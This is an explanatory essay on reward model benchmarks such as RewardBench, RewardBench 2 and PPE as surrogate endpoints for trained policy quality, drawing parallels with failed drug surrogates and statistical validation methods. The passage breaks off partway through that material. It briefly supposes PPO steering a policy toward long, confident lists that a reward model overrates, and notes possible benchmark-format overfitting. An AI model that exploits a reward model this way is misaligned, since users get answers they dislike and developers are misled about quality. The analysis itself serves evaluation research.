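# Reward model benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints for the behaviour of trained policies

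## What is a reward model benchmark, and what does its score stand in for?

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of language models need one because an ordinary program can check a sum or run a piece of code but can't judge most of what they want from an answer, such as whether a letter of condolence is well written. They collect preferences between pairs of answers, from people or from another language model, and fit the reward model to those preferences. They then use its scores to improve a language model, called the policy, either by selecting the policy's highest-scoring answers or by training it to produce more answers like them.

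A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers, with labels from its builders showing which answers are better. Its score is usually accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model scores the answer labelled better above any labelled worse. Developers use this score to compare reward models and tend to pick a high scorer, expecting that training with it will produce a better policy. But the benchmark doesn't involve training a policy, so that expectation needs separate evidence.

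### How a reward model learns from preferences

The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual way to turn such pairs into scores, a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that a judge prefers A:

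P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted probability that A wins is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If the annotator chose A, the loss, or penalty, on this pair is the negative logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. This tends to raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones, and the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the adjustment.

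The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a score means nothing on its own, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing one reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt. Plain accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a correct ordering counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 5, although a training algorithm can respond to that difference.

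Some newer reward models are ordinary language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict or a grade. Benchmark tables list them alongside Bradley–Terry models.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The policy's weights don't change.

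Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The answers change as the policy does, and after enough rounds they may look little like those in the pairs the reward model was trained on.

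Developers measure this drift with the KL divergence. For each answer that the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and average over answers. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the trained policy gives one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With no change it is zero. In PPO the developer usually has the algorithm maximize

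average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of drifting; Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. Best-of-N sampling shifts the distribution of answers too, even though it trains nothing, but the shift has a ceiling of ln N − (N − 1)/N. For 16 answers that comes to about 1.8.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model, by applying the Bradley–Terry loss from above to fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A reward model can still be used beforehand to select which of several sampled answers go into the pairs. In the loss, DPO replaces r(A) with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's current probability of writing A to its probability at the start of training. This quantity can also be used to score answers, so a DPO policy can serve as a reward model. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published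 a first ranking with its benchmark *RewardBench*, and three of the top five entries were DPO policies.

### How the benchmarks work

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released *RewardBench* in 2024 as a collection of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Where they could, they made the difference between the answers subtle but checkable, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. The items fall into four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets an item right when it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing would get 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the set holds 2,985 prompts. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training a policy against a reward model.) Many of the prompts came from tests that developers already used on finished language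 models.

That reuse was one reason Malik and colleagues built a successor, RewardBench 2. If a benchmark takes its prompts from the tests later used to evaluate the policy, the two scores may agree simply because they share material. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of them come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and Malik and colleagues used software to check that the prompts did not overlap with twenty common evaluations. Most of the answers came from twenty models.

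| Domain | Prompts | How the builders told right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged accuracy separately and had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Written rules on when to comply or refuse, then a check by hand |
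| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Questions with many correct answers, checked by hand |

Outside the Ties domain, each *RewardBench 2* prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Random guessing gets 25%. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training reward models that write out their judgements, compares the right answer with each wrong one separately and counts an item only if the reward model prefers the right answer all three times. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pass only 73% of such items if its errors were independent (0.9 cubed), and somewhat more if the errors cluster on the same prompts. Models that led on the original RewardBench scored 20 points or more lower on *RewardBench 2*.

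The Ties domain uses questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The other part depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scores "red" slightly above "green" and both far above "brown" does well, but one that strongly favours "red" over other correct answers does badly, and a policy trained on its scores might learn to answer only "red".

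The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, although the domains contain different numbers of items. One item in precise instruction following therefore affects the overall score about three times as much as one item in Focus.

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from two kinds of evidence. The human preference part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people, the prompts are in more than 121 languages, and the answers come from 20 models. Accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with the visitor's vote, excluding ties. Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank the 20 language models by how often it preferred their answers, and compared that ranking with the one from the votes. A reward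 model can misjudge many individual pairs and still rank the language models well if its mistakes cancel out.

The correctness part of PPE has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 answers in all. The prompts come from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so the errors are ones that a model makes. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong, except in some tests that had few usable prompts.

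This part of the benchmark is scored in several ways. One measure is accuracy on five pairs of answers per prompt, each with one right answer and one wrong. Another imitates best-of-N sampling by having the reward model choose among 1 answer, then 2, and so on up to 32, and plotting how often its choice is correct. A good reward model's curve keeps rising. On the coding prompts, the curves of many reward models turned down, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores very highly.

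### Where the scores stand at the end of 2026

Strong reward models now score in the high 90s on RewardBench and in the mid-80s on RewardBench 2. The largest set of top results comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose best model has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on about 40 million preference pairs. It scored 97.8% on RewardBench, 86.5% on RewardBench 2, 79.8% on the preference part of PPE and 87.2% on the correctness part. When Frick and colleagues published PPE in 2024, the best reward model they tested scored 69% on correctness. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came close on RewardBench 2 by giving a general language model a written procedure for judging answers, together with tools and checklists. This raised the model's score from 81.1% to 85.0%, or to 86.0% with extra reference material for individual items.

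Older reward models score much lower on the harder test. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a RewardBench 2 score of 45.5% for Starling-RM-34B, which topped the first RewardBench ranking.

The averages hide large differences between domains. The best Skywork model gets 99.2% on Focus and 67.8% on precise instruction following. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge that uses learned written criteria. It gets 81.9% on precise instruction following, against 64.1% for a Skywork model, but 72.4% on safety, against 96.7% for the Skywork model. A developer who cared mostly about one of these domains would choose differently from one who read only the total.

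Some of the highest scores may also be inflated. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tested this on JudgeBench, another public benchmark. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times ("KKKKK"), which has no bearing on which answer is right. When Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, the top Skywork model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other models from the same developers lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The larger drop is consistent with the top model having learned the benchmark's format, perhaps from test items in its training data. This evidence is indirect and comes from a small set of questions, and Wang does not treat it as proof. But most of these benchmarks publish all their items, so anyone can train on them, deliberately or by accident.

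### Why developers use benchmarks at all

The obvious way to judge a reward model is to train a policy against it and evaluate the policy. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but also "prohibitively expensive". A developer has to train and evaluate a new policy to learn whether each change to the reward model was an improvement.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling and 17 with PPO. Best-of-N took less work per reward model because all of them scored the same 16 answers per prompt, whereas PPO needs a new training run for each reward model. A benchmark takes even less work, since its answers and labels already exist.

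Medicine has long had the same problem. Trials that measure survival can take many years, so researchers often use a quicker measurement, such as cholesterol instead of deaths from heart disease. The quicker measurement is called a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters, in this case survival, is the true endpoint. Regulators have approved drugs based on surrogate endpoints, and some of those drugs later turned out to give patients no benefit or to harm them.

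Benchmark scores fit this scheme once the parts are in the right places.

| | Drug trial | Choice of reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Giving a new drug in place of the comparison treatment | Swapping one reward model for another in a fixed training pipeline |
| Surrogate effect | Change in the laboratory marker | Change in benchmark score |
| True effect | Change in survival | Change in the quality of the trained policy |

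In a "fixed pipeline", the starting policy, training prompts, algorithm and settings all stay the same, as a trial keeps the rest of the patients' care the same. In a small comparison of this kind, Wang, He and colleagues trained one starting policy against different reward models, including FsfairX and ArmoRM. ArmoRM scores 3.6 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench 2 (66.5% against 62.9%), but the policy trained against it scored 2.1 points lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. One swap cannot show how often the benchmark score and the policy's performance move in opposite directions, and MT-Bench is an imperfect measure of quality because a language model does the grading. The true endpoint is also harder to define here than in medicine, where it can be as unambiguous as death. Frick and colleagues used votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, while Malik and colleagues used an average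 over nine automatic tests.

### Two substitutions

People often call a reward model a proxy, and that makes it easy to run together two substitutions.

During training, the reward model's score stands in for human judgement, because people can't read every answer the policy writes. Disagreement between people limits how well this can work, since a single score per answer can't represent opposing preferences. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a preference dataset from Anthropic. They also found annotators with opposing preferences in 46% of the examples in MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements of each pair of answers.

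Before training, the benchmark score stands in for the quality of the policy that training will produce. The table shows this substitution, with the reward model in the place of the drug. The reward model's accuracy on answers the policy didn't write matters only so far as it predicts the policy's quality.

A reward model can match human judgement on a benchmark and still train a bad policy. For example, it might agree with people on 95% of the benchmark's pairs, all written by existing language models, which makes it a good stand-in for human judgement on those answers. PPO might then steer the policy towards a kind of answer that the benchmark does not contain, such as long, confident lists, which the reward model scores highly and people dislike. Conversely, a reward model that loses most of its points on chemistry questions might still train a good policy for customer service.

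The benchmarks differ in how they treat human judgement. The preference part of PPE measures agreement with human votes directly. Most of RewardBench 2 tests checkable correctness instead, because Malik and colleagues thought preference labels were too subjective to use as a target. A high score on RewardBench 2 shows that a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a narrower ability than predicting what people like. With either benchmark, inferring a trained policy's behaviour from the score is still a prediction.

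## How did surrogate endpoints mislead drug approvals?

Researchers have tested many predictions based on surrogate endpoints by later running the long trials that those endpoints had allowed them to skip. Several of those trials found more deaths or illness among patients whose laboratory results had improved.

### Heartbeats and sudden death

A heart attack damages heart muscle, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Many survivors have premature beats, in which a main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. In the 1980s many cardiologists believed that suppressing these beats would save lives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes their reasoning. Premature beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart back into rhythm, and large population studies linked 25% to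 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. The drugs encainide and flecainide reduced premature beats, which a portable recorder can count, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted that reduction as evidence that the drugs worked.

Experts disagreed about this at the time. Leefmann draws on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who describes a conference that the FDA and drug companies organized to choose an endpoint. By Holman's account, most of the speakers favoured the surrogate, which was also cheaper. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that premature beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. Several FDA members acknowledged that fewer premature beats did not guarantee a benefit to patients, but the agency accepted the surrogate anyway.

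The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested the drugs against the true endpoint, death. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 heart attack survivors and kept the 1,727 whose premature beats decreased. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already done well on the surrogate. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%) (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

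Milder side effects such as fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. A doctor who saw a patient with a steadier heartbeat and no new symptoms therefore had no reason to suspect the treatment. The danger became visible only when the investigators compared deaths in two randomized groups.

### Blood sugar and heart disease

Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar by making the body respond better to insulin. High blood sugar damages blood vessels, and people with diabetes have more heart disease, so doctors expected a drug that lowered blood sugar to prevent complications. The usual marker is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Standard laboratory methods measure it consistently, an advantage that Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) stress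 in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. Short trials showed that rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c, and on that evidence the FDA approved the drug in 1999 and the European Medicines Agency approved it in 2000 (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*).

*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports the RECORD trial, which tracked heart outcomes in 4,447 people already taking one of two older diabetes drugs. Of these, 2,220 added rosiglitazone and 2,227 added the other older drug. After five years, HbA1c was still lower in the rosiglitazone group. Over an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group were hospitalised or died because of cardiovascular disease. But heart failure hospitalised or killed 61 patients on rosiglitazone,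 compared with 29 in the comparison group, which is about 2.6 extra cases for every 1,000 patients treated for a year.

In the RECORD trial, the estimated risk of heart attack was 14% higher with rosiglitazone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 63% higher, so the trial did not settle whether the drug also caused heart attacks. A team at Yale later obtained individual patient records from 33 trials and found 33% higher odds of a combined outcome that included heart attack, heart failure and death, according to AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*. Europe had already suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA restricted its use the same year, but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

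### Cholesterol and heart attacks

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks. Researchers also found Japanese families with a mutation that disabled CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. These families had very high HDL and somewhat lower LDL, the "bad" kind. This discovery prompted companies to develop drugs that block CETP (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*).

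Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first to reach a large trial, ILLUMINATE, with 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%, both changes in the hoped-for direction. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. It had by then counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without, in groups of about 7,500, according to KevinMD's *RIP Torcetrapib* (2006). The final analysis put the risk of death 58% higher with torcetrapib and the risk of a major cardiovascular event 25% higher. The surrogate had misled Pfizer, but the trial revealed the harm before approval, and the drug never reached the market.

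Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg, an effect unrelated to blocking CETP. This increase doesn't explain the deaths well. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises in blood pressure died less often than those with smaller ones. The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and patients whose potassium fell more than the median had a higher risk of death. Both comparisons are between patients who took the drug, so other differences between them could be responsible. The cause of the deaths remains unknown.

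### Tumour growth and survival

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow the blood vessels that feed them. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Most people with metastatic breast cancer die because the cancer progresses, so it seemed reasonable to expect that slowing its growth would help them live longer.

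Miller, Wang and colleagues (2007) describe E2100, the trial behind the approval, in *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer*. They assigned 368 patients to bevacizumab with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel and 354 to paclitaxel alone. Median progression-free survival was 11.8 months with bevacizumab, double the 5.9 months without it. Median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among eligible patients, 243 of 347 had died in the bevacizumab group and 240 of 326 in the other. Severe high blood pressure affected 14.8% of patients on bevacizumab and none on paclitaxel alone.

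The FDA approved this use in February 2008, although its advisory committee had voted 5 to 4 against it. The agency used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on the strength of a surrogate while the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. Pazdur (2010), who directed the FDA's cancer drug office, reviewed the results of those trials in the memo *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*. The gain in progression-free survival was 0.9, 1.2 or 2.9 months, depending on the chemotherapy, compared with 5.5 months in the FDA's analysis of E2100. None of the four trials of bevacizumab in breast cancer showed longer survival, and the drug's side effects killed between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients.

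Part of the problem was how the surrogate was measured. The FDA had relied on an interim analysis of E2100, done after 357 of the 546 planned events. Early results vary more than final ones, and Pazdur suggested that the 5.5-month gain might have been a "random high". Doctors and patients also knew who was getting the drug, and judging from a scan whether a tumour has grown is partly subjective.

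Genentech, the manufacturer, contested the withdrawal at a two-day hearing in June 2011, but the advisers voted 6 to 0 in favour of withdrawal (The ASCO Post, *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*). The FDA revoked the approval that November (PBS NewsHour, *FDA Revokes Avastin Approval*, 2011), three years and nine months after granting it. The evidence against bevacizumab is weaker than the evidence against the drugs in CAST. The FDA's estimate from E2100 was a 13% lower death rate, with an interval from 28% lower to 5% higher, so a small survival benefit remains possible, although the company failed to show one.

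### Blood pressure and stroke

Blood pressure has been a much better surrogate for stroke. Population studies show that people with higher blood pressure have more strokes, but this correlation alone would not have been enough to validate the surrogate, because premature heartbeats and low HDL also predicted bad outcomes. The stronger evidence comes from randomized trials of many drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways.

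In 2009 Malcolm Law, Joan Morris and Nicholas Wald pooled 147 such trials. A reduction of 10 mm Hg in systolic pressure, or 5 in diastolic, cut strokes by 41%, compared with the 36% that population studies had predicted. Five classes of drug gave broadly similar protection, among them diuretics, which make the kidneys remove salt and water, and calcium channel blockers, which relax the artery walls. If one class had protected patients through some effect other than lowering blood pressure, the other classes should not have matched it.

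Evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke doesn't automatically carry over to other outcomes. In 2000 the organizers of ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure drugs, stopped testing doxazosin because patients taking it developed heart failure at about twice the rate of those on an older diuretic. Average systolic pressure in the two groups differed by only 2 or 3 mm Hg.

### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

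In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed the possible routes from a disease to a patient's outcome, showing where a drug and a surrogate might act along them. A surrogate is most reliable when both the disease and the drug affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets described four ways this condition can fail.

| Pattern | Consequence | Cases |
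|---|---|---|
| The marker is off the causal path | Changing the marker does nothing for the patient | HDL cholesterol |
| The marker lies on only one of several paths | The drug improves one path and the disease does its damage through the others | Rosiglitazone's missing heart benefit; probably bevacizumab |
| The drug acts by a path that bypasses the marker | The marker improves while a separate effect harms the patient | CAST; heart failure on rosiglitazone; deaths on torcetrapib |
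| The marker is insensitive to the drug's effect | The drug helps but the marker doesn't move | Interferon gamma |

In CAST, the separate path was plausibly the drugs' effect on conduction. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical impulse as it spreads through the heart. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, explain that an impulse normally dies out because the tissue behind it needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. But if the impulse travels round a loop, for instance around a scar, and the tissue has recovered by the time it returns, it can keep circling. The loop has to be longer than the impulse's speed multiplied by the recovery time. At 50 cm per second and a recovery time of 0.25 seconds, the loop must be longer than 12.5 cm. Halving the speed reduces that minimum to 6.25 cm. A drug that suppresses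 stray beats by slowing conduction can therefore make a fatal rhythm easier to sustain. Lane and Tinker mention other possible causes, including new shortages of blood to the heart, and the trial didn't establish the mechanism. A follow-up trial of moricizine, the third drug in CAST, had similar results.

How rosiglitazone causes heart failure is better understood. Komajda, McMurray and colleagues note in *Heart failure events with rosiglitazone in type 2 diabetes* that drugs of its class cause the body to retain fluid, which strains a weak heart whatever the patient's blood sugar. Fluid retention explains the extra heart failure, but not why better blood sugar brought no overall cardiovascular benefit. That lack of benefit suggests that much of these patients' heart disease had other causes, such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

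Torcetrapib's side effects could have caused the deaths, but *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review of the evidence on HDL, argues that they can't fully explain the drug's failure, because a related drug, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure and still failed to reduce cardiovascular deaths. Dalcetrapib raised HDL without lowering LDL, so it came close to a test of HDL alone. Nurmohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked for a company developing a drug of this type, report similar evidence from genetic studies, in which people who inherit variants affecting only HDL have no lower risk of heart disease. A later drug, anacetrapib, did reduce heart attacks, by about as much as its effect on LDL and similar particles would predict. These results suggest that high HDL is associated with a lower risk of heart disease but does not cause it.

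Bevacizumab is harder to classify. Miller and colleagues found that its effect on tumour growth weakened over time, so once the drug stopped working, the cancer may have progressed as far as it would have without it. Deaths from side effects may also have offset some of the benefit.

None of these drugs illustrates an insensitive marker, one that misses a real benefit, because regulators and companies usually drop a drug that fails on the surrogate. Interferon gamma is a rare exception. It treats chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited condition in which white blood cells can't make the chemicals they use to kill bacteria. Researchers expected the drug to restore that ability and could have judged it by measuring the chemicals in the laboratory. Instead, they counted serious infections in a trial published in 1991. These struck 14 of 63 patients on the drug and 30 of 65 on placebo, while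 the laboratory measurement hardly changed. If that measurement had been the endpoint, the drug would have appeared not to work. A developer who trains policies only against the highest-scoring reward models can likewise reject one that would have produced a good policy, and would have no way to find out without training against it.

### How much do surrogates overstate benefit?

In a 2013 study, Oriana Ciani and others found that trials whose main outcome was a surrogate reported larger effects than trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. A 2022 article by Ciani and colleagues gives the adjusted ratio of odds ratios as 1.46 and describes this as overstating the benefit by more than 40%. If a trial of a patient outcome found an odds ratio of 0.80, a comparable surrogate trial would find about 0.55 (0.80 / 1.46).

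The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 2.04. It also compares different trials of different treatments, and adjustment can't remove every difference between them. A drug can legitimately have a larger effect on a marker than on survival. Doctors and insurers overstate the benefit when they read the improvement in the marker as the improvement in the patient. Researchers often gave readers little help in avoiding this mistake. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which 107 used a surrogate as the main outcome. Only about a third of those 107 reports discussed whether anyone had validated the surrogate.

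### What surrogates save

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, give the reasons for using surrogates in spite of all this: trials need fewer patients, less follow-up and less money. A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by 20% and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of deaths they need is

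4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630

If 1% of patients die each year, a drug trial that measures deaths has to follow almost 16,000 people for four years. If the same drug shifts a blood marker by half a standard deviation, a trial that measures the marker needs only about 126 patients and may have a result within weeks.

Delay also harms patients. Median survival with metastatic breast cancer was 18 to 24 months when Pazdur wrote the bevacizumab memo, so many patients who might have benefited from an effective drug would have died before a survival trial ended. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for the same reason. Surrogates worked well in that case. Ayupova and colleagues cite the amount of HIV in the blood, because lowering it reliably predicts slower progression to AIDS.

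### How regulators use surrogates now

The FDA still routinely approves drugs on the basis of surrogate endpoints. It did so for 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012, according to an FDA figure cited by Ayupova and colleagues. The agency considers a surrogate validated when trials have shown that a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on patients. HbA1c still counts as validated for diabetes drugs, despite rosiglitazone. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" can support accelerated approval for serious diseases without a satisfactory treatment. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab received accelerated approval in 2023 because it reduced amyloid protein in the brain, and the FDA converted this to full approval after the confirmatory data came in.

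Other regulators attach similar conditions. The European Medicines Agency can grant a one-year conditional authorization, which it renews annually until the company supplies the missing evidence. Japan's 1991 guideline allowed approval of cancer drugs that shrank tumours, but since 2006 Japan has required survival data for the major cancers.

These arrangements depend on confirmatory trials, and many of those have come late or failed to show a benefit. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In draft guidance published in August 2025, the agency asked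 companies that run randomized cancer trials to check survival for signs of harm, even when the main endpoint is a surrogate.

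## When does medicine accept a surrogate as valid?

Regulators need a pass-or-fail test to call a surrogate validated, and statisticians have proposed several since 1989. The early tests use data from a single trial to check whether the surrogate accounts for patients' outcomes. Later tests compare many trials to check whether a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients. A regulator needs that prediction to decide on a new drug, and a developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score needs a similar prediction about the trained policy's behaviour.

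### Prentice's conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed the first formal definition. A marker counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether a treatment changes the marker is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the true endpoint. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true endpoint. The definition leads to four conditions that researchers can look for in trial data:

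- The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | T) ≠ P(S).
- The treatment changes the true endpoint: P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y).
- The surrogate and the true endpoint are associated: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the true endpoint is independent of the treatment: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The last condition on the list, independence, matters most. Suppose blood pressure is the surrogate for stroke. Among patients whose pressure is 130, those on the drug and those on placebo should have strokes equally often. If the patients on the drug have more, the drug seems to affect stroke risk in a way that blood pressure doesn't capture. Similarly, encainide and flecainide suppressed premature heartbeats, the surrogate in their case, but increased deaths.

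Researchers can rarely establish independence, because it is a claim that no difference exists. A trial that finds no remaining effect of the treatment may be too small to detect one. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, measured this risk with data from an email marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, using early website activity to estimate the effect on purchases. The estimates were off by 24.9%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for such failures detected a problem in only 11% of the runs.

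Hidden differences between patients cause a separate problem. A trial randomizes who gets the treatment, but it can't randomize who ends up with which marker value. Chen gives an example in which an unmeasured trait U, say general fitness, affects both the surrogate and the outcome:

S = T + U and Y = S + U

Here the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, which is the ideal case, yet the independence condition fails. Of two patients with S = 1, the treated one (T = 1) must have U = 0, so Y = 1, and the untreated one must have U = 1, so Y = 2. The untreated patient does better at the same surrogate value. The condition can also hold when the surrogate misses part of the effect. If the treatment has an extra benefit of one unit that bypasses the surrogate, so that Y = S + U + T, both patients have Y = 2 and the condition holds, although the surrogate carries only half of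 the treatment's effect.

The second condition is also awkward, because it requires a treatment that changes the true endpoint. Researchers therefore can't use these conditions to validate a marker until they have an effective drug and a trial long enough to show that the drug works. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive.

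In 1992 other statisticians replaced the strict independence condition with a proportion, the share of the treatment's effect that disappears after adjusting for the surrogate. If a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients and the adjusted figure is 4, the surrogate explains 60% of the effect. But the proportion is very imprecise when the drug's total effect is small, and it can fall below 0% or above 100%. In Chen's example, the treatment's effect on the outcome is +1 before adjustment and −1 after it, so the proportion is 200%.

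### Evidence from many trials

In 1997 Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes proposed using each trial as one data point. For each trial they took the treatment's effects on the marker and on the true endpoint, and they asked how well the first predicted the second across trials. This method requires a stable relationship between the two effects, whatever causes it, but no longer requires the marker to account for the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint.

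*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) separated two quantities that people had tended to confuse. One is the association between surrogate and outcome across patients, after removing the treatment's effect on both. The other is the ratio of the treatment's effect on the outcome to its effect on the surrogate. If a drug lowers a marker by 10 units and adds two months of life, the ratio is 0.2 months per unit, and one could multiply the next drug's effect on the marker by this ratio to predict its benefit.

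However, a ratio from one trial is no evidence that the prediction will work. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that the treatment's average effect on any single variable it affects can be multiplied by a constant to match its average effect on the outcome. Only further trials can test whether the same constant works again. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and three colleagues extended their method to many trials and gave each kind of association its own R², the share of variation in one quantity that another predicts.

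The individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome across patients within trials. The trial-level R² measures how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome across trials. In its simplest form the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two effects. Four invented trials show the calculation:

| Trial | Effect on the marker | Gain in survival (months) |
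|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 1.6 |
| D | 4 | 1.5 |

The correlation R is 0.85, so R² is 0.72, which means that variation in the marker effects accounts for 72% of the variation in survival gains. Having more patients in each trial would make the estimates of its marker effect and survival gain more precise, but the correlation would still be based on only four trials.

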